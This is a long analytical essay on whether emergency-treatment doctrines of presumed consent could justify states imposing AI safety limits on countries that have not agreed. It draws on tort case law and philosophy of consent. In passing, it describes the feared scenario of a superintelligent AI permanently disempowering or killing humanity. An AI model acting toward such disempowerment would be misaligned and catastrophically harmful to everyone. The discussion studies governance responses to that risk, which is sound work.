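# Presumed consent in medical emergencies as a model for imposing AI catastrophe prevention

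## What is the argument from emergency treatment to imposed AI rules?

Presumed consent is agreement that other people assume on behalf of someone they cannot ask. In the standard case, a patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious, and a blood transfusion will save her life. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's consent for a transfusion, and she has not given it. Most people think the doctors may go ahead, because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. The philosopher David Enoch (2017) opens *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with this case, which is common in the literature on consent.

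The same reasoning might extend from patients to states. Suppose a group of governments limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, because they believe a more powerful one could kill everyone. Another state has not agreed to the limit, but the group applies it there anyway, thinking it will save that state's people as well as its own. The governments could justify this much as the doctors would, by saying that the people they are protecting would want it and that there was no time to wait for them to say so.

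Many developing countries could have AI rules imposed on them. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* counts them among the countries most exposed to the biological and cyber risks of advanced AI, since their health systems have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences. It also warns against presenting them with a system that advanced economies designed. The parallel with the patient is imperfect because these governments, unlike her, can be asked for consent.

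Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Doctors may treat a patient without her consent when they cannot ask her, when delay would do her grave harm, and when nothing suggests that she would refuse. How far the law really goes in this direction is the subject of *What may doctors do without consent?*
2. They may do so because she would have agreed, and the same reason holds for anyone else in her position, including a state. *Why should consent that was never given count?* examines that reason.
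3. The prospect of an AI catastrophe puts states that have not agreed to a safety rule in her position. This is really three claims. One is that such a state cannot give or refuse consent (*Can a country be incapable of consenting?*). Another is that delay would be grave (*Is there too little time to ask?*). The last is that there is no known objection, meaning a refusal, past or present, that those who act know of or have reason to expect (*What follows when a government or its people have objected?* and *Is denying the danger a refusal or a sign of incapacity?*).
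4. Other states may therefore impose the rule. Even if everything before this holds, it remains to settle which states, and within what limits (*Who could act as the doctor, and under what safeguards?*).

A rival argument reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that the unwilling state's AI projects endanger everybody else, so it doesn't depend on what that state would have wanted. *Does a refusal still count when it endangers others?* compares the two arguments.

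The third step is the most difficult, and two further examples from Enoch help show why. In one, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander cannot warn him quickly enough, perhaps because they share no language and an interpreter is still on the way, so he physically holds the man back. The man is awake and actively withholding his consent. The bystander's defence is that the man would have agreed, or changed his plans, if he had known about the bridge. In the other example, a citizen has never accepted the state's authority, and the defence is that he would have accepted it if he had been rational.

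Each case imagines a different condition under which the person would consent, such as being conscious, informed or rational. A government that rejects an AI rule because it thinks the danger is small is not unconscious, so saying that it "would have agreed" must mean that it would have agreed if it knew more or reasoned better. Outsiders then have to decide what it would have concluded. This is easy enough in the bridge case, because anyone can inspect the bridge, but the danger from AI is much harder to inspect.

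### Kinds of consent

Several kinds of agreement, and of imagined agreement, go by the name of consent.

| Kind | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Agreement that a person or state has really given, in words or by conduct | A woman tells her neighbour that he may borrow her ladder |
| Tacit consent | Actual consent given by conduct or silence, where a convention makes this count as a yes | A patient sees the needle and stretches out her arm for a blood test |
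| Hypothetical consent | Agreement that someone would have given under stated conditions | A commuter would have let a colleague use his umbrella, had she asked |
| Presumed consent | Hypothetical consent that others assume and act on because they cannot ask | A neighbour sees water running from the house of a family who are on a flight, and goes in to shut it off |
| Subsequent consent | Approval given after the act | The family land, hear about the leak and thank him |

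Tacit and presumed consent are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters for states. A patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe consents tacitly, because her silence counts as agreement under a convention they both know. No such convention covers an unconscious patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that some writers therefore reject presumed consent as a "myth" or a "fiction", since a person does not agree to emergency care merely by carrying no card that forbids it. The entry offers a more modest reading, on which doctors claim only that the patient would have consented if she had been able to decide. They infer this because most people would consent and they have no special information to suggest that she is different.

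The argument about AI needs the modest reading. A state does not join a treaty by staying silent while others sign it, and there is no apparent diplomatic convention that would count its silence as consent. Those who want to impose the rule would have to show that most states, or most people, would accept it, and that nothing suggests this state is an exception.

Presumed consent also refers to policies under which hospitals take organs from the dead for transplant unless the person had opted out. Supporters of these policies stress how easy it is to opt out. That defence does not work for an AI rule imposed on unwilling states, because the rule's purpose is to let no state opt out.

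Subsequent consent is also harder to rely on for imposed AI rules. The family can see the wet floor, and a patient who recovers can read her medical notes. But if an AI rule works, the catastrophe never happens, and the state it saved may have little evidence that it was ever in danger. That state might never consent, even if the rule was justified.

Some philosophers think hypothetical consent is worthless. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which deals with AI and political authority, dismisses it in passing as "not worth the paper it isn't written on". Enoch defends it, but only for some purposes.

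### AI catastrophe and the rules meant to prevent it

An AI catastrophe here means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. The main fear is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) distinguish superintelligence from dangers that humanity could probably survive, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or police states. They worry most about a system capable of permanently disempowering humanity, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

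People disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a high figure for a profession to report about its own work. But most respondents did not put the chance that high, so it is hard to dismiss a government that doubts the danger as uninformed.

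The case for binding states that have not agreed starts from the idea that one developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted together without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out the critics' point that each state has a reason to keep building even if all of them would be better off stopping together. The paper itself argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If that is right, states could get actual consent and would have much less need to presume it.

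Demand for common limits goes well beyond one institute. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) identifies the lack of red lines, above all for AI that nobody could control or contain, as the main gap in global governance. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), about 68,000 people signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires something close to actual consent before superintelligence is built, but the statement does not require such consent for the ban itself.

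An imposed AI rule is a restriction on building or using AI that one state or group of states applies to others that have not agreed to it. Such rules take four main forms:

- **Export controls:** a state limits who may buy AI chips, as the United States has done in what the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes as attempts to throttle Chinese development.
- **Market rules with effects abroad:** a large market regulates AI, and countries outside it must decide how to position themselves, at a real cost whichever way they choose, as Mathias Risse of Harvard University points out.
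- **A moratorium enforced on non-members:** the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow its parties, as a last resort, to seize or destroy AI hardware in states that never joined.
- **Threats against AI projects:** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe rivals who deter any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

The further one of these forms reaches into another state's territory, the more its defenders need a justification such as presumed consent. A state that refuses to sell chips withholds something of its own, like a pharmacist who declines to supply a drug, and the pharmacist does not need the customer's consent. Destroying a data centre on foreign soil is much closer to operating on somebody. Threats fall in between, since, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, the prospect of sabotage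 alone could cause countries to police themselves.

### Where the argument comes from

No one appears to have published the argument in the form given above. It is a reconstruction that joins the philosophy of consent to existing proposals for AI rules. Those proposals rest on other grounds. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence and cite Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a duty of states to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence.

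The closest thing to presumed consent is Scher and colleagues' remark that they expect other countries to sign "once they understand AI risks better". This is a forecast of actual consent. It would become the emergency argument only if someone used that expectation to justify acting before those countries signed. The draft does not do this. It offers benefits and, where necessary, economic sanctions to persuade reluctant countries.

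Medicine has already entered the AI debate by another route, with the opposite lesson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. The disease is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day, and the surgery is superintelligence. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, thanks to the medicine it would develop. If *x* is the chance that launching it at once kills everybody, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

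(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The model counts only people now alive, and when Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile.

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences. People want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and a sum of life-years doesn't capture these wishes. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who would impose a halt based on a similar calculation. Bostrom's comparison also creates a problem for the emergency argument, because a government could know everything that advocates of a halt know, accept a substantial risk of catastrophe, and still prefer the operation. Its refusal to halt would then come from a different judgement about which risk to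 run, which more information might not change.

### Rulers and physicians

The comparison between ruling and healing goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that a sick man, rich or poor, must go to the physician's door, and that everyone who needs governing must likewise go to the door of the man who knows how to govern. He is complaining that cities ignore those with knowledge. The passage does not justify a physician imposing treatment, and its patient comes to ask for help.

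Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation, goes much further. Its main speaker holds that physicians are physicians "whether they cure us against our will or with our will", so long as they act from knowledge and leave us healthier. If a physician forces a patient to do the better thing, the patient may say anything except that he has received harmful or unscientific treatment. The speaker then applies this to rulers who compel their subjects to act more justly. On this view, skill and a good result are enough, whether or not the patient approves before or after treatment. Someone who defended an imposed AI rule on these terms would have no reason to ask what the unwilling state would have agreed to.

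According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informed consent displaced the older ethos of "doctor knows best" over the twentieth century, and a patient with no medical training can now veto a treatment that many experts recommend. The encyclopedia's version of the requirement has an exception for severe jeopardy to third parties, but none for the patient's own good. If an adult Jehovah's Witness who is able to decide refuses a transfusion on religious grounds, doctors must respect her refusal even if she will die without the blood.

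## What may doctors do without consent?

The Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood because she is able to decide. If she arrived unconscious and nothing on her showed her religion, doctors could lawfully give her the transfusion under the emergency exception, which lets them treat without consent when certain conditions hold. If those conditions did not hold, treating her without consent would be battery, the legal wrong of touching somebody without permission, even if the treatment helped her.

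### How the exception arose

American courts first described the exception in cases where it did not apply. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. He did it skilfully, but the court would not rule that the left ear's condition was urgent enough to excuse him. The judges added that if an accident left someone unconscious and in need of prompt surgery, the law would imply consent.

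In *Pratt v. Davis*, heard by two Illinois courts in 1905 and 1906, a surgeon had removed the womb of a woman with epilepsy and admitted deceiving her about the operation. The judges accepted that a surgeon might proceed without express consent in a sudden and critical emergency, but her case was not such an emergency.

The best-known case is *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). A woman said a surgeon had removed a tumour when she had agreed only to an examination under ether. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". *Resuscitating Consent* (Wright, 2022) treats these words as the foundation of the patient's right to refuse. Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon must operate before anyone can obtain consent. The woman lost because she had sued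 the hospital rather than the surgeon.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later turned such remarks into a rule. Its Restatements summarise American case law, and courts often adopt their wording although nothing obliges them to. Section 892D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1979, sets two conditions for acting without consent:

- An emergency makes it necessary, or apparently necessary, to act before there is a chance to ask the person or somebody empowered to consent for them, in order to prevent harm to that person.
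- Whoever acts has no reason to believe that the person would decline if asked.

The word "apparently" protects a doctor who misreads the situation. The section covers only harm to the person treated, so it does not authorize treating one person to protect another.

The institute is now replacing that Restatement volume by volume. Its members approved a volume on medical malpractice on 17 May 2024, according to the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2024). Section 12 of that volume, "Informed Consent: Duty and Exceptions", mainly concerns what doctors must tell their patients. Hall, one of the drafters, explains in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (2024) that American states split almost evenly between requiring doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know and requiring them to disclose what competent doctors would normally disclose. The drafters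 set out both standards without choosing between them.

The general rule on emergency action without any consent is in a companion volume on intentional torts. *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, by the volume's lead drafter, Simons, gives a draft of the rule that is stricter than section 892D in two ways. The person must act for the purpose of preventing or reducing a risk to the other's life or health, and must reasonably believe that this risk substantially outweighs the other's interest in being left alone. The rule also covers people who aren't doctors, and Simons applies it to a passer-by who tackles a man out of the path of a car and breaks his arm.

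Hall says that consent law sets the minimum standard below which a doctor becomes liable, and does not aim for ethical perfection. A doctor who escapes liability may therefore still have acted badly. The emergency exception shows what courts will excuse, and anyone who wants to extend it to states needs to argue separately that the excuse is justified.

### The case of Darlene Allen

Early on 6 July 1999, a police officer brought Darlene Allen to Rockford Memorial Hospital in Illinois after arresting her for driving under the influence of drugs. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *In re Estate of Darlene Allen* (2006) relies largely on the testimony of her doctor, Arthur Proust, for its account of what happened. The officer told him that she had driven on a bike path, hit a tree, and then driven on the wrong side of the road at about five miles an hour. A breath test was negative. She was carrying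 her sister's bottle of Soma, a muscle relaxant. A pharmacy had filled it with 20 tablets the day before, but only seven remained. Even if her sister had been taking them as directed, nine were unaccounted for. Allen told a nurse that she had taken two, and thought she had done so at 11 p.m.

She had signed a form agreeing to treatment. But when Proust explained that he needed a urine sample, she tried to get up and walk away, but could not keep her balance. Her speech was slurred, and she was sleepy one moment and aggressive the next. According to Proust, she clawed, punched, kicked and spat at the staff. He decided she was not competent to refuse. On his orders, nurses took urine through a catheter, drew blood, and gave her two drugs to counter a possible overdose. The tests showed that she had also taken opiates, benzodiazepines and marijuana.

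Allen sued, but died before the case was resolved. Her estate then sued Proust, the hospital and several staff for medical battery, alleging that their real motive was to help the police. The trial judge granted the defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is proper only when no important fact is in dispute. The estate appealed.

Illinois had few precedents, so the appeal judges assembled a test from the state's standard jury instructions and section 892D. The hospital side had to establish four things:

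1. There was a medical emergency.
2. The patient needed treatment to protect her health.
3. It was impossible or impractical to get consent from her or from someone authorised to consent for her.
4. There was no reason to believe that she would decline the treatment, given the opportunity to consent.

The majority agreed with Proust that there was an emergency and that Allen needed treatment, although his evidence was tentative. He testified that she might need immediate intervention, but that he did not know whether she did. If she had also taken tricyclic antidepressants, he said, she could suddenly lose consciousness and the ability to protect her airway, and he might then act too late. He described a doctor's job as "to assume the worst". The majority took his opinion as true because the estate had brought no medical expert to contradict him.

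The majority therefore accepted a possible danger as an emergency. They also accepted a test as treatment, which the estate did not contest. Hospitals depend on this freedom to test. The LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes evaluating every patient who cannot consent, to find out whether they need emergency care, as usual practice. The same reasoning would help those who want to act on AI before anyone has proved the danger, but perhaps only as far as investigating it. Proust forced a test on Allen to find out what was wrong, while a ban on building an AI system goes much further than investigation.

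Justice McLaren agreed that the case should go back, but thought the emergency was open to dispute. According to a nurse's note, Allen was in the hospital at 1.15 a.m.; according to Proust's report, she arrived at 2.45. The nurses took the samples at about 3.27, so she had waited either about 40 minutes or more than two hours. "Time is a constituent element of an emergency," McLaren wrote, and asked why, if this was one, nobody had treated her sooner. The majority answered that, without expert evidence to the contrary, the discrepancy cast no doubt on Proust's diagnosis. McLaren's argument seems stronger, because a court doesn't need a medical expert to judge how long a patient waited, even if it needs one to explain what an overdose can do. A longer wait would also have left more time to telephone a relative.

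The judges then turned to consent. They agreed that Allen could not give or refuse it herself, because she was disoriented, unresponsive and violent. They did not infer this from the drugs alone, and contrasted her with a very drunk patient in Rhode Island who had been able to question his doctor about the proposed procedure. (*Is denying the danger a refusal or a sign of incapacity?* takes up how courts judge capacity.)

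The hospital side's argument failed on the question of whether somebody else could have consented for her. Illinois's Health Care Surrogate Act ranks the people who may decide for a patient, including a guardian, a spouse, an adult child and a parent. The judges held that doctors do not have to work through this list in an emergency. But the hospital side still had to explain why it was impractical to reach anyone with authority to consent, and it did not. Proust did not know whether anyone had tried to contact the sister, whose name was on the bottle. The judges accepted that there might not have been time to contact anyone, but they would not assume it.

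The two sides had also failed to address what Allen would have wanted. No one had asked Proust whether he had reason to believe she would refuse if she were capable of deciding. The record did not even show that he was meeting her for the first time that night. The judges did not treat her struggles as the answer, because they were asking what she would have decided in a clearer state of mind.

They reversed the summary judgment on these two points, the missing surrogate and the patient's own wishes, and sent the case back for further proceedings. They did not decide whether Proust had committed battery, although Geisinger (2021), in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*, cites the case as one in which the emergency rule freed the doctor from liability.

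The judges never had to decide whether the staff were helping the police, and the four-part test has no requirement about motive. Simons's draft requires the person to act for the purpose of protecting the other's life or health, so it would not cover a doctor who forced the test on Allen purely to gather evidence. A state that restricted a rival's AI partly to prevent a catastrophe and partly to protect its own lead would have trouble relying on the same wording.

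### Implied consent and necessity

Courts have given two reasons for the exception. The Illinois judges relied on implied consent. They thought it "logical to assume" that a patient who needs prompt attention and cannot consent would agree. The LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* (1993) refers instead to what people in general want, and says that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care just because they were too incapacitated to agree to it.

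Many lawyers dislike the phrase "implied consent." The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, which reproduces part of a draft of the intentional torts volume, criticizes courts for using it for several different things. These include actual consent given without words, emergency action without any consent, and even cases in which the person objected. The draft lists presumed consent and the emergency doctrine as separate categories, but Simons regards the emergency doctrine as an unusually compelling instance of presumed consent because life or health is at stake.

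The other reason is necessity. Its leading statement is Lord Goff's speech in *Re F*, a 1989 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. F was a woman in her thirties with a severe mental disability who lived in a hospital and had formed a sexual relationship with another patient. Her doctors and her mother believed that pregnancy would be disastrous for her and wanted her sterilised. F could not consent, and under English law at the time, nobody, not even a court, could consent for an adult. The Lords held that the operation would be lawful if it was in her best interests.

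Lord Goff set two conditions for acting out of necessity. It must be impracticable to communicate with the assisted person, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in the assisted person's best interests. He did not ask what F would have agreed to, which would have been a strange question because she had never been able to decide such a matter. He also said that the principle was based on necessity, not emergency, so it could cover everyday care such as dressing someone or taking them to the dentist. UBC Wiki extends the same defence to acts that preserve a person's property, which would cover a neighbour who shuts off the water in an empty house.

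He then ruled out what he called officious intervention. Necessity does not justify intervening when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or when the intervention goes against the known wishes of the person being helped, to the extent that they can form those wishes rationally.

Implied consent and necessity give the same answer for an unconscious stranger, but they differ for two kinds of patient. One is a patient like F, who was never able to make such decisions, so she has no earlier wishes for doctors to consult. According to the LSU Law Center, the American exception does not cover routine care for chronically incapacitated people, who should have a legal guardian. The other is a patient with unusual values. Under implied consent, her values are part of the justification for treatment because they determine what she would have said, whereas under necessity doctors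 start from what is good for her and treat her wishes as a limit.

American law has moved towards following a patient's own values, even when someone else decides for her. Kohn (2024), in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, reports that states once told guardians to act in a person's best interests but now typically require "substituted judgment", meaning the decision the person would have made. Under a model law on health care decisions, surrogates may fall back on best interests only when they cannot reasonably find out the patient's wishes, and even then they must consider her values.

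The argument for imposed AI rules has so far relied on implied consent, since it claims that the unwilling state would have agreed. Its supporters could instead appeal to necessity and argue that the rule is in the best interests of the state's people, whatever their government would have said. But this would help them little under Lord Goff's limits, because the government is normally the more appropriate body to protect its own people and may have made its wishes known.

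American lawyers also use "necessity" in another sense. The ALI Adviser lists it, like self-defence, as a defence that can succeed even when the person affected objects. Someone who crosses a neighbour's land to escape a fire does not claim to be acting for the neighbour's good. This defence is closer to the rival argument from harm to others.

### Only what cannot wait

The exception covers only the treatment that the emergency requires. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon in Nova Scotia was repairing a hernia when he found that the patient's testicle was diseased. He removed it, believing that it endangered the man's health and perhaps his life. The court upheld his decision because putting off the removal would have been unreasonable. The judge preferred to base the ruling on a surgeon's duty to act in such an emergency, rather than on a fiction of consent.

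In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor in British Columbia was performing a caesarean section when he found fibroid tumours in the wall of the womb. He thought another pregnancy would be dangerous, so he tied the woman's fallopian tubes. This time the patient won. Any further pregnancy was some way off, so she could have decided for herself after she woke up. The convenience of doing both operations at once did not justify acting without her consent.

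American courts draw a similar line. In *Tabor v. Scobee*, as the law firm Gilman & Bedigian summarises it, a surgeon removing a patient's appendix found infected fallopian tubes and removed them too. The court held that this went beyond the exception. Geisinger cites a 1960 Louisiana decision that the exception does not apply to a "precautionary measure", because there is no need for immediate action. This precedent is a problem for the AI argument, since limits on AI are generally precautions against systems that nobody has built yet. Supporters would have to show that waiting would remove the chance to prevent the harm, as it might have with Allen.

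A grave illness is not by itself an emergency. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Sekerez v. Rush University Medical Center* (2011) summarises the case of a man with terminal leukaemia and pneumonia who refused the drug Lovenox three times and received it anyway. The appeal court found that the evidence did not establish an emergency that could excuse the lack of consent, and reversed a ruling for the defendants.

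There is less agreement on how serious the threatened harm must be. The LSU Law Center limits the exception to saving life or preventing permanent disability. Under MDedge's looser test, the harm from delay must be significant, but the treatment need not be lifesaving. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), quoted in *Do You Know What You Need to Know About Informed Consent?*, an American federal appeals court said that the harm from failing to treat must be imminent and must outweigh any harm that the treatment threatens. The court said that even then a doctor should try to get a relative's consent if possible.

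The permission is also temporary. Lord Goff said that a surgeon who operates on someone temporarily unconscious should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient comes round. Once the doctor can ask the patient, section 892D no longer applies, because it covers only action that must be taken before there is an opportunity to obtain consent. A patient who wakes after emergency surgery may refuse the next operation, even if it would complete the first. On this model, an AI rule that outsiders imposed on a state in an emergency would also be temporary. They would have to seek the state's actual consent as soon as they could, and could not keep the rule in force merely because it had been justified at the start.

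Doctors may not create the conditions for the exception themselves. If a patient has refused a treatment, the LSU Law Center says, a doctor who waits until she is unconscious and then gives it to her commits battery. A refusal that she wrote down in advance has the same force. Kohn gives the example of a woman whose written directive rules out resuscitation and whose doctor resuscitates her without consulting it. Under section 19 of the new intentional torts volume, that is a battery. (*Shine v. Vega*, a Massachusetts case about a conscious patient's refusal, comes up in *What follows when a government or its people have objected?*)

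Simons explains why courts should not let doctors relax these limits, even if doctors could correctly predict most patients' answers. If a reliable guess were enough, a doctor or nurse could skip the conversation and treat each patient as the typical patient would prefer. Simons therefore treats actual consent as the "gold standard", which the law should apply whenever feasible. A poll showing that most people in most countries want limits on AI would be a similar guess. It might show what a silent country would say, but it would not excuse failing to ask a country that can answer.

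### Who has to prove it

Courts disagree about who must prove consent when a patient sues for battery. Geisinger reports that Canadian courts require the person who did the touching to prove consent, while courts in the United Kingdom usually require the claimant to prove there was none. Fewer than half of American courts have considered the question, and most of those agree with the British courts. The new intentional torts volume takes no position. Geisinger prefers the Canadian rule, arguing that the alternative treats contact with a person's body as acceptable until she proves she did not agree to it.

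A doctor who invokes the emergency exception, by contrast, concedes that the patient did not actually consent to the treatment. In *Allen* the exception was a defence, so the hospital side had to establish every part of it, and gaps in the record counted against the hospital. The estate had not shown that anyone could have reached the sister, or that Allen would have refused the test in a clearer state of mind, but at that stage it did not have to.

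In practice the burden can be lighter than this suggests. According to the LSU Law Center, parents who sue a hospital for treating their child without permission would need expert testimony that there was no basis for believing in an emergency, and most juries would be unwilling to award damages for beneficial care given in good faith. Proust had a similar advantage, since his own opinion was enough to establish the emergency when no other doctor had contradicted it. A coalition that imposed an AI rule could not expect the same advantage. The state subject to the rule could call its own experts, and the survey of AI researchers suggests it would easily find some who thought the danger small.

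## Why should consent that was never given count?

The judges in Darlene Allen's case wanted to know what she would have decided in a clearer state of mind. Outside hospitals, what someone would have agreed to often makes no difference. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, imagines that someone weeds her garden and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price if he had asked. He may be right that she would have agreed, but he has no claim to the money. Anyone who thinks that doctors or a coalition of states may rely on hypothetical consent has to explain how their case differs from the gardener's.

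### Two objections

Consent is a power to change what other people may do. When a woman invites a guest into her house, for example, she makes it permissible for him to enter. Enoch considers the objection that such a power has no effect until its owner uses it. If she never invited the man, it doesn't help him that she would have. Enoch compares this to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions, or to claiming a medal for a race that one would have won. The best-known version of the objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in his criticism of John Rawls. Rawls derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of a real one.

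The other objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. The unconscious patient would have agreed to the transfusion for a reason. Perhaps she is afraid of death, or cares about people and projects that she can return to only if she survives. Those seem to be reasons enough to give her the blood, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the transitivity argument. Applied to the patient, it runs:

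1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

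The two objections are stronger together. If consent matters because it expresses a person's will, then consent she never gave doesn't count, because it doesn't express her will. If it matters only because it shows what she has reason to want, those reasons are enough without her consent.

Doctors could still act despite the transitivity argument, because they could point to the patient's wish to live. The argument is a bigger problem for an imposed AI rule. A coalition might say that an unwilling state would agree to the rule because an AI catastrophe would kill its people. But this presumed agreement adds no justification beyond the danger itself, so it cannot justify the rule if the danger does not.

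Hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?" Someone who asks this can think that Jesus's choice is a good guide to what is right without believing that his choice makes it right. In the same way, if most governments would accept a limit on AI, that may be a sign that the limit is fair. But Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters as more than evidence.

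### Two unconscious patients

Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who each need a transfusion to survive. One would have agreed to it, and the other is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusions. Neither has consented, and Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. Yet giving blood to the Christian Scientist seems worse. Enoch is not sure it would be wrong, but he is sure the two cases differ, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused.

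A critic could answer that her religious beliefs explain the difference without appeal to hypothetical consent. Enoch replies that the particular beliefs don't matter. If she were a Jehovah's Witness instead, the doctor would have the same reason to hold back, which is that she would refuse on the basis of her own commitments. The doctrine itself cannot be his reason, since he probably thinks it is false.

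The same holds for patients who would agree. One might agree out of fear of death, another out of blind obedience to doctors, and another because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which, as long as the patient would have said yes. Enoch compares this to solubility in water, which several different physical structures can produce. When any of those structures would have produced the effect a biologist is studying, the best explanation is that the substance is soluble, even though its solubility depends on one particular structure. Enoch therefore accepts the first four steps of the transitivity argument and rejects the fifth. The patient's consent depends on her reasons, but it can still be what makes the transfusion permissible.

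This reply could help a coalition that had independent grounds for thinking a state would agree. For example, the state might have backed similar limits before, whether because it feared extinction or because it feared that its rivals would get ahead. But a coalition that expects agreement only because it believes the danger is grave is considering only its own reason for agreeing. That coalition is vulnerable to the transitivity argument in a way that the doctor is not.

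### Non-alienation and the final say

Enoch adds a patient who, when conscious, refuses the transfusion as firmly as the Christian Scientist does, but because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may go ahead if this patient passes out, even though he would have refused if awake. The difference is in how each patient regards the refusal. The anxious man may see his fear as something to overcome and wish that it did not control him. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse and also wants to be someone who refuses, so giving her blood would be an assault on who she is.

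She would lose what Enoch calls *non-alienation*, which is being treated in line with her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can protect it, provided the imagined conditions bring out what a person really stands for and filter out what she would rather be rid of.

Autonomy also includes having the final say, which Enoch calls "sovereignty" and which hypothetical consent cannot protect. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He understands the risk and appreciates her concern, but he insists because it is his body. No deep commitment of his depends on the salt, but she wrongs him if she still refuses, because the decision is his to make. Even if she could prove that he would decline the salt after thinking about it for longer, she would still wrong him, because he has actually decided to have it.

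Another of Enoch's examples, which he credits to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, is a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but resent your taking it without asking. A government could easily feel the same about a limit on AI. It might sign the treaty if the coalition invited it to, but object strongly to being bound by a treaty it had never seen.

Enoch thinks that in politics people care about living by their own deeper commitments and about having the final say, but especially about the final say. Suppose two sides reach an impasse and one coerces the other, explaining that its policy fits the losers' own deeper commitments. Enoch finds it ludicrous to claim that this leaves the losers' freedom intact. If a dictator governs exactly as his subjects' commitments require but gives them no say, the result is "still very much a dictatorship". Enoch concludes that accounts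 which base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless", because political authority is mainly about who gets to decide, and hypothetical consent cannot stand in for someone's decision.

He is writing about governments and their citizens, but the conclusion seems to apply at least as strongly to a coalition and an outside state, because the people of that state have no vote in the coalition, while citizens of a democracy can vote against the government that coerces them.

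A defender of imposed AI rules could reply that the coalition wants only to prevent one dangerous act, as the bystander at the bridge does, and does not claim to govern anyone. This is a fair distinction, and Enoch does not hold that the final say always wins. He discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in her score. If she insists that it is not a mistake, her colleagues might still change it, perhaps out of loyalty to her own musical commitments, but they cannot claim to be respecting her final say. A coalition could likewise argue that the danger is grave enough to override a state's decision, but it would then give up the claim that the state had in some sense agreed.

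An imposed limit that suited a people's deepest commitments would still be less objectionable than one that violated them. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, as a boxer's consent might if boxing itself is wrong. But to tell such limits apart, the coalition would have to judge which of another country's commitments were deep and which resembled a fear of needles. Enoch doubts that even a person's own state should make such judgments.

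### Huemer's conditions and Stark's limited defence

The philosopher Michael Huemer asks when hypothetical agreement can justify force at all. Practical Ethics' *So what if I would agree?* sets out two conditions from his book *The Problem of Political Authority*:

- It is impossible to obtain the person's actual agreement.
- The person would agree without any significant change to their values.

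The unconscious patient meets both conditions. Doctors fail the first if they knock out a conscious patient to operate. They fail the second if they operate on someone whose religion forbids surgery, because that patient would agree only after giving up the religion. Mazik (2022), in *Does the state have the right to coerce?*, reports that Huemer also excludes an unconscious patient who refused the operation beforehand on religious grounds. The conditions are close to the legal test for emergency treatment.

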